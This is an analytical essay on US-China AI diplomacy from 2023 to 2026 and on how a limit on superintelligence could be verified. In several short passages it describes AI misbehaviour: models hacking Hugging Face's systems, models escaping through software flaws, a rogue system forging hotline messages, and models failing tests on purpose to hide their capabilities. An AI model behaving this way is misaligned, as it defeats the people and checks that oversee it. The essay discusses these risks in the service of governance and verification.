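When President Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, they agreed to have their experts discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Chhabra has since joined Anthropic. China sent officials from five government bodies and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

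The governments published separate accounts of the meeting. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). In the Chinese account, in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), China protested against American "restrictions and repression" and called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. The meeting produced no decisions or joint statement, according to China-US Focus (2024).

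Part of the trouble may have been who attended. China put its Foreign Ministry's North America department in charge instead of the officials who usually negotiate about AI (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). That suggests Beijing mainly wanted to steady the relationship, while Washington wanted to discuss particular dangers. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also blames the make-up of the delegations and recommends that both countries send senior officials together with technical experts.

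When Biden and Xi met for the last time, in Lima in November 2024, the White House announced that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chinese scholars describe the agreement the same way. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University calls it a clear red line.

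This is the clearest agreement the two countries have reached on AI, but neither gave up much to make it. The United States had already made the same promise on its own in 2022, and there was no sign that China wanted a machine to launch its missiles. The statement also doesn't stop either country from using AI to detect an attack, assess it and recommend a response. An officer with five minutes to approve a machine's recommendation would still count as being in control under the statement, even if he had no time to question the recommendation. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic. He proposes that both sides go through the steps of a nuclear decision one at a time and work out where AI is too dangerous.

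The Geneva talks never had a second round under Biden, and the Trump administration showed little interest at first. Sun says both governments promised to continue cooperating on AI after Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in 2025, but chip controls took up most of their attention.

### Beijing, May 2026

Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking, made the subject more urgent in spring 2026. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists, from exploiting the most powerful models. He thought China was willing to talk because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

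On 19 May China's Foreign Ministry announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House fact sheet on the visit listed 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, but did not mention AI. Trump confirmed to Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails. He said they were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other", but that he wanted some.

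Neither government is known to have published Bessent's protocol. It would have to address the fact that anyone, including a criminal, can download China's open-weight models. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep open-weight policy and export controls out of the talks so that the two sides can make progress on shared technical risks. That would probably make the talks easier, but it would also leave out the simplest way for a non-state actor to get a capable model.

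### Washington, September 2026

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York on 20 September, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. China's Commerce Ministry called this the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and each government published a list of what they had agreed.

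The two texts are almost identical. The American one, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, promises a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has the same two promises with "AI" in place of "SI". The White House said the next exchange would take place "by" November 2026, and China said "in" November. Both wrote "next", presumably because they counted the New York talks as the first.

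AI was seventh of the eight items on China's list, between drug enforcement and two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo. It was vaguer than the trade items. For example, the White House said that China would import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Coal imports can fall short of that target, but a promise to exchange views seems hard for either government to break unless it skips the talks. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that analysts still thought the summit useful because working groups can stop disputes from getting worse.

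### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, nine days before Trump and Xi met again, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two governments to use the dialogue to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to be able to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

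Under Bessent's plan, the two governments could share testing methods without promising to use them. A Chinese official could learn how the Americans check whether a model can help make a biological weapon, and then approve a Chinese model that had failed the check. Exchanges could still help, because a government that wants to test for a danger may not know how. But a rival could also learn from a good test for hacking ability what to train its own models to do.

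Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for an hour on 19 November. The official Chinese account appears in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. In that account, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. The Chinese account does not mention this. If China confirms it, the agreement will extend the Lima statement far beyond nuclear weapons.

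However, Bessent described the agreement in three ways. He first said that it covered "any military decisions", then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and finally that no major operation should begin without a person involved. The last version is by far the weakest, because a commander could satisfy it by ordering a thousand drones across the Taiwan Strait, even if the drones then chose every target. This version would therefore not rule out the lethal autonomous weapons that Anthropic refused to support in its dispute with the Pentagon.

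### Did the November session take place?

Neither government is known to have announced by early December that the promised exchange had happened. On 24 November, the Chinese magazine Caixin still described it as due that month, in a caption to Gilad Abiri's (2026) article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?"). Abiri suggests that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system, which is close to what Bessent had proposed two weeks earlier.

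The governments may have met without saying so, or they may regard the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. A missed date would mean little by itself, because Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. But if officials have not met by then, the dialogue will have produced less than the Geneva talks, which at least had named delegations and published accounts.

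### What only one side has stated

| Subject | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons (2024) | Stated by the White House | Accepted by Chinese scholars close to the talks |
| A protocol to keep models from non-state actors (May 2026) | Stated by Bessent | No known statement |
| The dialogue and the incident channel (September 2026) | Stated | Stated |
| Calling AI "super intelligence" (September 2026) | The White House says both sides agreed | Official texts still say "AI", except when reporting Trump's words |
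| Exchanges on testing before release (November 2026) | Bessent expects them | No known statement |
| People in military decisions (November 2026) | Bessent says the leaders agreed | Not in the official account of the meeting |

Bessent may still be right despite China's silence, since official accounts are short and Beijing may not want to discuss its armed forces in public. But the dispute over the name is a reason for caution, because the White House reported an agreement that does not appear in China's own documents. Chinese commanders are also unlikely to change their plans because of an American television interview. The military agreement will matter more if China's Defence Ministry repeats it, or if it appears in the memorandum on crisis communication that the two armed forces in September promised to conclude.

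### How the incident channel would work

Bessent worked on the channel with Chinese officials before the September summit, but nobody has said publicly who will staff it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that nobody has said what should happen after an alert. The two sides also have not explained which incidents would count, as Berkowitz noted, or how much they would tell each other.

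OpenAI's accident in July, when its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, shows why these details matter. If the models had broken into a Chinese bank instead, officials in Beijing would have seen a skilled attack coming from American computers and could reasonably have suspected American intelligence. Xiao Qian, one of Sun's colleagues at Tsinghua, warns that governments may find it hard to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. A quick message from Washington might have settled the matter if Beijing had believed it.

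Washington could have sent that message only if it knew about the accident. The channel therefore depends on companies noticing accidents and promptly telling their governments. The Super Intelligence Force has told American companies to report incidents. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, in some cases within an hour, but an AI that misbehaves inside a laboratory might not count as one.

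Each government would also have reasons to keep quiet. By sending an alert, it would admit a failure and reveal something about what the failed system could do. If a model had escaped by using an unknown flaw in common software, a government that gave a full warning would be describing that flaw to the other country's hackers. The two sides could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on a short message, such as "this is ours, it is an accident, and these are the addresses to block".

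The channel is also vulnerable because it is part of the trade talks. Bessent and He, its sponsors, are powerful and meet often, but a tariff dispute could interrupt the work. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### What the Moscow hotline could and could not do

Some commentators have compared the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was actually a teleprinter. Its designers chose text because they thought written messages were less likely to cause misunderstandings than a hurried conversation through interpreters. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, when the Americans had needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters.

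The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, by mistake, and President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards it. Soviet ships nearby might have thought the United States was joining the war, so Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow what the aircraft were doing. An AI channel would be most useful in similar cases, when one side knows that something is harmless but it looks threatening to the other.

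The hotline could not make either side honest. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter used it to protest. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, answered that the Afghan government had invited them, although Soviet forces had just killed the head of that government. Countries can also build a very good channel for warnings and keep racing. The hotline did not slow the arms race, and the Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 nuclear warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986.

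China has also been less willing than the Soviet Union was to take calls during a crisis. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two countries already had a defence telephone link.

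Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, prefer to model AI talks on the 1998 agreement under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. Officers who already know each other may also be quicker to believe a warning. But Beijing cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024.

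A hotline would also be less useful in an AI accident than in a missile launch. Johnson could call his aircraft back, but if a company lost control of a superintelligence, its government could warn Beijing and yet might be unable to stop the system. The warning would still help if it came early enough for both countries to disconnect the computers the system was using. They would need to have planned that together beforehand, and neither has announced such a plan. They would also have to keep the hotline off ordinary networks so that the system could not forge messages.

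### Xi's calls for control and Trump's resistance

At the White House in September 2026, Xi said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Earlier that day, Trump had written that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this to mean that he still opposed guardrails. His administration is even more opposed to global rules. In September 2025, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

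Each position suits the country that holds it. China is behind, so it would gain from rules that slowed the United States. Its position also wins goodwill from countries that have no frontier models and want a say in how others use theirs. Xi's phrase commits him to very little, because it leaves open which people should be in control. An AI that obeyed only the party leadership or helped it suppress critics would meet his standard.

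The United States is ahead, so it has more to lose from a common limit. At the UN it would have one vote among 193. Trump can get warnings about Chinese accidents through a channel with China alone, and by refusing general rules he avoids giving anyone else a say over American companies. But if the United States rejects rules for itself, it will have little standing to ask for them when a Chinese model becomes dangerous. Bessent wants American laboratories to respond to dangerous Chinese models by staying ahead, but this would not help much against a system that had escaped its makers' control.

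Each side also treats the other's interest in talks as a sign of weakness. Bessent says Beijing wants guardrails because it is losing. Chinese state media and commentators say Washington asked for the talks because it fears China is gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). These stories help both governments defend the talks at home, but they make concessions harder, since a concession would seem to confirm the other side's story.

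### Competing international efforts

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use the technology, and each government co-sponsored the other's. But in February 2025 China signed the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, and the United States refused to.

China has since founded its own international organisation for AI cooperation, and in July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. The American equivalents, such as the Pax Silica supply chain initiative, are mostly about selling and protecting technology. A country that joins one side's effort may still buy from the other.

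A reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry on 28 September whether Beijing had given up its broad approach, since the new channel looked more like the narrow American one. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not answer directly. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported that he said the UN should remain the main channel. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that he also said China was willing to keep talking to the United States. The two approaches are compatible, but only the American one has so far led to an agreement between the countries that build the most capable systems.

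### Unofficial talks

Scientists and former officials have kept talking even when their governments would not. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since October 2019. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing and proposed red lines for AI. One, which goes well beyond anything the two governments have accepted, was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

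People in these talks can suggest ideas that an official could not, and their governments can disown the ideas if they go badly. A Tsinghua expert quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and proposes smaller steps, such as exercises in which both sides work through an imagined AI accident. The two countries would quickly learn from such an exercise whether they meant the same thing by an "incident".

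The unofficial talks cannot commit anyone, and Chinese participants probably have less freedom than American ones to depart from their government's policy. The two governments have yet to agree on what to call the technology, so the talks' most useful product may be the three reports the Brookings and Tsinghua teams have published on what AI terms mean in each country.

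## Could a limit on superintelligence be checked?

Two governments that both wanted to stop might still keep racing if each suspected the other of carrying on in secret. A limit on superintelligence would need inspectors, unlike the talks and the warning channel that the United States and China have agreed on, because a country could break the limit inside buildings that are also used for ordinary work.

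### What an agreement could limit

Nobody can inspect a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, so an agreement would have to limit something that leads to one.

| Limit on | What inspectors could observe | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factories, shipments and data centres | Smuggled and hidden chips |
| Training compute | How many chips ran, for how long and on what | Companies want to keep their methods secret |
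| Tested capabilities | How a model does on agreed tests | A model may hide what it can do |
| AI that builds its successors | Company records, and how a company divides its compute | It looks like ordinary programming |

Chips are the easiest thing to check, because they are physical objects that only a few factories can make. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising things to verify. But counting chips doesn't show what they were used for. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, with computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s, could perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks at full speed. Inspectors who knew only the number of chips couldn't tell whether they had been used in those weeks to train a banned model or to answer customers' questions.

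Capability tests come closer to measuring what people fear. However, a company could submit a weaker model than its best, and a clever model could fail a test on purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that testing products on sale reveals nothing about systems that a government or company keeps for itself.

AI that builds its successors is the hardest to limit. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", but AI already writes much of the code at AI companies, and there is no obvious point at which help becomes self-improvement. Anthropic has published measures of how much of its research AI does, but a Chinese inspector would need the company's internal records to confirm them. A limit on the total compute used for research would be easier to check. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has suggested that companies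 use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

### A verification scheme, step by step

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) deliberately assume conditions that make verification difficult. Developers can train one model across many small data centres, algorithms improve quickly, and the agreement covers even secret military uses of AI.

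Each country would first declare its AI chips and their locations. The other would compare the list with sales records from Nvidia, Huawei and the factories that make the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author worked on the AI Futures Project's plan, reports the project's estimate that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. A Chinese company would be unlikely to declare smuggled chips if it expected punishment, so the agreement would probably need an amnesty.

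Inspectors would then visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that this could begin immediately if countries let the inspectors in. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment, so that inspections reveal less about it.

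Meters on the power supply and the network would show roughly what the chips were doing. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while those that serve customers mostly send text. If the agreement limited each cabinet of chips to 10 megabytes a second, sending one full update of a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours. Ordinary training would then be too slow to be practical. But some newer training methods exchange data much less often, and in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time writing answers, as it does for customers.

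So inspectors would sometimes need to know exactly what the chips had computed, and no company wants to show that to a rival country. Harack and colleagues would use cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short code calculated from a piece of data. Nobody can work out the data from the code, but anyone who receives the data later can recalculate the code and confirm that the data hasn't changed. One version of their scheme works like this:

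1. Devices on a data centre's network cables calculate commitments for everything that goes in or out, and the inspectors receive the codes.
2. The inspectors choose some pieces of work at random.
3. The data centre sends the data for those pieces, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
4. Computers there confirm that the data matches the codes, check it against the rules and report only whether it passed.

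Inspectors would only have to check a random sample of the work. If one in every 1,000 pieces broke the rules and inspectors checked 5,000, their chance of catching at least one violation would be 1 − 0.999^5000, or 99.3%.

Some advanced chips can already produce commitments using confidential computing. But in July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip, and Washington is unlikely to trust Huawei's chips any more than Beijing trusts Nvidia's. Inspectors can't examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Separate network devices look more promising, because they don't need the most advanced chips and the two countries could make them together. Harack and colleagues think a concentrated effort might produce such devices in as little as several months.

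*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) develops the fingerprinting of a cluster's inputs and outputs as a way to prove that a data centre did no undeclared work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that doesn't require the two countries to agree to trust any digital part, because repeated calculations and physical monitoring would expose tampering.

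None of these devices would find a data centre that nobody had declared. Governments would need satellites, spies and informants to find one. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then ran a secret programme with tens of thousands of staff. Western governments learned how large it was only after a scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. A secret AI project might need far fewer people, especially if AI did much of the research. Whistleblowers would also be more likely to expose American than Chinese cheating, because an American can go to the press with much less risk of prison.

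| Step | Possible today? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Declare chips and sites | Yes | Reliable records of smuggled chips |
| Inspect the sites | Yes | Permission to enter |
| Monitor power and network use | Partly | Agreed limits and meters that both sides trust |
| Check the work without seeing secrets | No | Tested network devices and a neutral data centre |
| Use intelligence and whistleblowers | Yes | Safe ways for Chinese whistleblowers to come forward |

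Harack and colleagues conclude that nobody could verify limits on data centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology would take one to two years to develop. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the AI Futures Project estimates that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, plus 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre. American companies spend far more than that on AI, so time and political permission are likely to be bigger obstacles than money.

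### How better algorithms weaken a compute limit

Even if inspectors found every chip, a limit on training compute would become less effective each year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year. If that continued, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would need much less later:

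| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 11,600 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1,900 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 320 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 54 |

The last column assumes that each chip performs 10^15 operations a second without stopping. Inspectors could hardly miss 11,600 chips, but they might miss 54, which would fit in one large cabinet.

The limit would have to fall sixfold every year to keep allowing only the same level of ability. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that rules for large developers apply from 10^25 training operations instead of 10^26, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). At that rate of progress, this tenfold cut would make up for only about 15 months.

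The higher threshold, 10^26 operations, may already be out of date, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer. Kaplan wrote in December that many used considerably fewer. An inspector enforcing that limit would have had no reason to stop them. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could still have exceeded the threshold, since the claim covers only "most" models.

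Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A cap on a country's total chips would therefore hold up better than a cap on each training run. Researchers would also have fewer chips for experiments, so they would take longer to find the better algorithms that weaken the cap.

Better algorithms make hidden chips more dangerous. Suppose China hid 1.5% of its chips, the share that the AI Futures Project thinks might escape detection. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, then after about two years and four months those chips could do as much as all of China's chips can do now. The project thinks a hidden effort would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, but its plan would also slow the improvement of algorithms.

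Ordinary computers could eventually undermine a limit too. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that governments could leave phones and laptops alone, because hundreds of small chips are a poor substitute for one H100, which costs about $40,000. Harack and colleagues are more concerned about the most powerful gaming chips, which they consider nearly as capable as AI chips. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run better algorithms will let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, in which case a compute limit can only delay it.

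### What nuclear inspections achieved

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Under the Baruch Plan, which it presented to the United Nations, an international authority would have controlled all dangerous atomic work, starting with uranium mining. But the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, and no country could have vetoed punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first and objected to such intrusive controls. The two countries never agreed, and the Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949.

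An AI agreement could fail over the same question of who goes first. Beijing would have little reason to open its data centres while American companies kept improving their models. The question should be easier to settle now than in 1946, because China already has good models and both countries could open their sites on the same day.

Later missile inspections worked much better. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the two superpowers destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. For 13 years, American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The Russian factory still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the Americans X-rayed containers to tell which was inside. Under the later New START treaty, a country could cover its warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their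 design. Cryptographic commitments would serve a similar purpose in a data centre.

The comparison has limits. A data centre can switch from serving customers to training models within hours by changing its software, but a missile factory can't turn a permitted missile into a banned one that way. The 1987 treaty also took six years to negotiate, and AI could change enormously in that time.

Good inspections can't save an agreement that a government no longer wants. Inspectors left Votkinsk in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from it. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and that treaty expired in 2026. Friedman makes the same point about AI in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*: monitoring can show whether a country has broken a rule,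 but it can't give the country a reason to keep following the rule as the balance of power changes.

Countries may have a reason to comply with a limit on superintelligence that they didn't have with limits on missiles. A country that secretly built extra missiles could expect to control them. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that very advanced AI would turn on its makers under current conditions, so a country that cheated might be the first to be harmed. That risk would deter only leaders who agreed with him.

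### The main proposals

| Proposal | What it would allow | What inspectors would have to check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Existing models and small training runs | Chips, training and some research | Better algorithms erode it |
| Joint international project | One shared frontier project | That nobody runs another one | Whoever controls it has no competitor |
| Capability thresholds | Progress up to an agreed level | Models as well as data centres | Models may hide their abilities |
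| Shared safety research only | Everything | Almost nothing | The race continues |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a treaty for a moratorium, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would track chips and ban training runs above 10^24 operations. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched within that limit in about two and a half years, which helps explain why the draft also restricts research. Research is much harder to inspect than a data centre, since two people can discuss a better algorithm in private. The institute's researchers accept that the United States would lose its lead under the treaty and that secrets might leak, but they consider racing more dangerous.

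A joint international project would be easier to monitor because people from both countries would work there. Harack and colleagues rate agreements to pool resources as verifiable today. However, each government would also want to know that the other had no secret project, and checking this would require the same inspections as a moratorium.

The philosopher William MacAskill wrote about such a project in January 2026, in a series listed in Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill*. The same month, he proposed in *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* that the United States promise to pause frontier development for one month once an expert panel decides that an intelligence explosion is starting. Countries that verifiably paused too could send delegates to help draft treaties. One month is shorter than the American lead, so the United States could pause without losing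 it. But a month is very little time to write treaties about AI weapons, space and democracy, even with AI to help. MacAskill presented the idea as unfinished work that he didn't plan to continue.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out a far more detailed scheme called Plan A. The United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that both could audit. Companies would keep training models, but only up to a capability limit that the two governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause once AI was about as capable as the best human experts, and use it to work on alignment. Superintelligence would arrive around 2040. If the agreement broke down, the countries would destroy the data centres built under it, so that a new race wouldn't start with far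 more compute.

Plan A deals with verification more thoroughly than with disagreement. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan makes computing visible but doesn't give the two governments procedures for making decisions. They might see the same test results and still disagree about whether to raise the ceiling. Kokotajlo's team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo himself sees about a 15% chance of catastrophe even if it does.

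The plan would also require companies to publish their AI research, partly so that outsiders could spot unsafe work. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement warned that open research might produce an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90% of improvements in algorithms depend on large amounts of compute. Secrecy carries risks too, because China would have more reason to invest in its own research if the United States withheld its findings. And if only the two governments knew of an algorithm that efficient, each could run it secretly.

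### Safety research that rivals could share

Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if every limit failed, because no country gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. They point out that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. These locks made Soviet bombs safer without making them more powerful.

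Few kinds of AI safety research separate safety from power so neatly. Training on human feedback, for example, improves both.

| Research | How it could help a rival | Suitable for sharing? |
|---|---|---|
| Devices for verification | It could check the other country better | Yes, because both need to trust them |
| Reports on accidents | It might learn about a flaw that hackers could use | Yes, after the developer fixes the flaw |
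| Ways to monitor and contain AI agents | It could safely use models it doesn't fully trust | Mostly |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | It could train a model to pass the tests, or to gain the abilities | General methods, but not every question |
| Ways to make AI follow instructions | It would get better products and more obedient weapons | Only if the danger of losing control outweighs this |

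For this reason, Harack and colleagues recommend that governments keep some of their tests secret. They also want governments to let academics from different countries work on verification together. This work could begin before any treaty, and each country would more easily trust a device that its own scientists had helped design.

Critics can object that any sharing helps the other side. If American researchers showed China how to contain its AI agents, the Chinese army might start using the agents sooner, and Chinese researchers could use the time saved to make AI more capable. Friedman doubts that the US government would accept the openness about algorithms that Plan A requires.

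As with a moratorium, how much these costs matter depends on whether a government fears losing control more than losing to its rival. If American leaders thought the two outcomes equally bad, they would gain nothing by helping Beijing control its system. If they thought losing control would be worse, they should share any method that reduced that danger more than it helped China get ahead.
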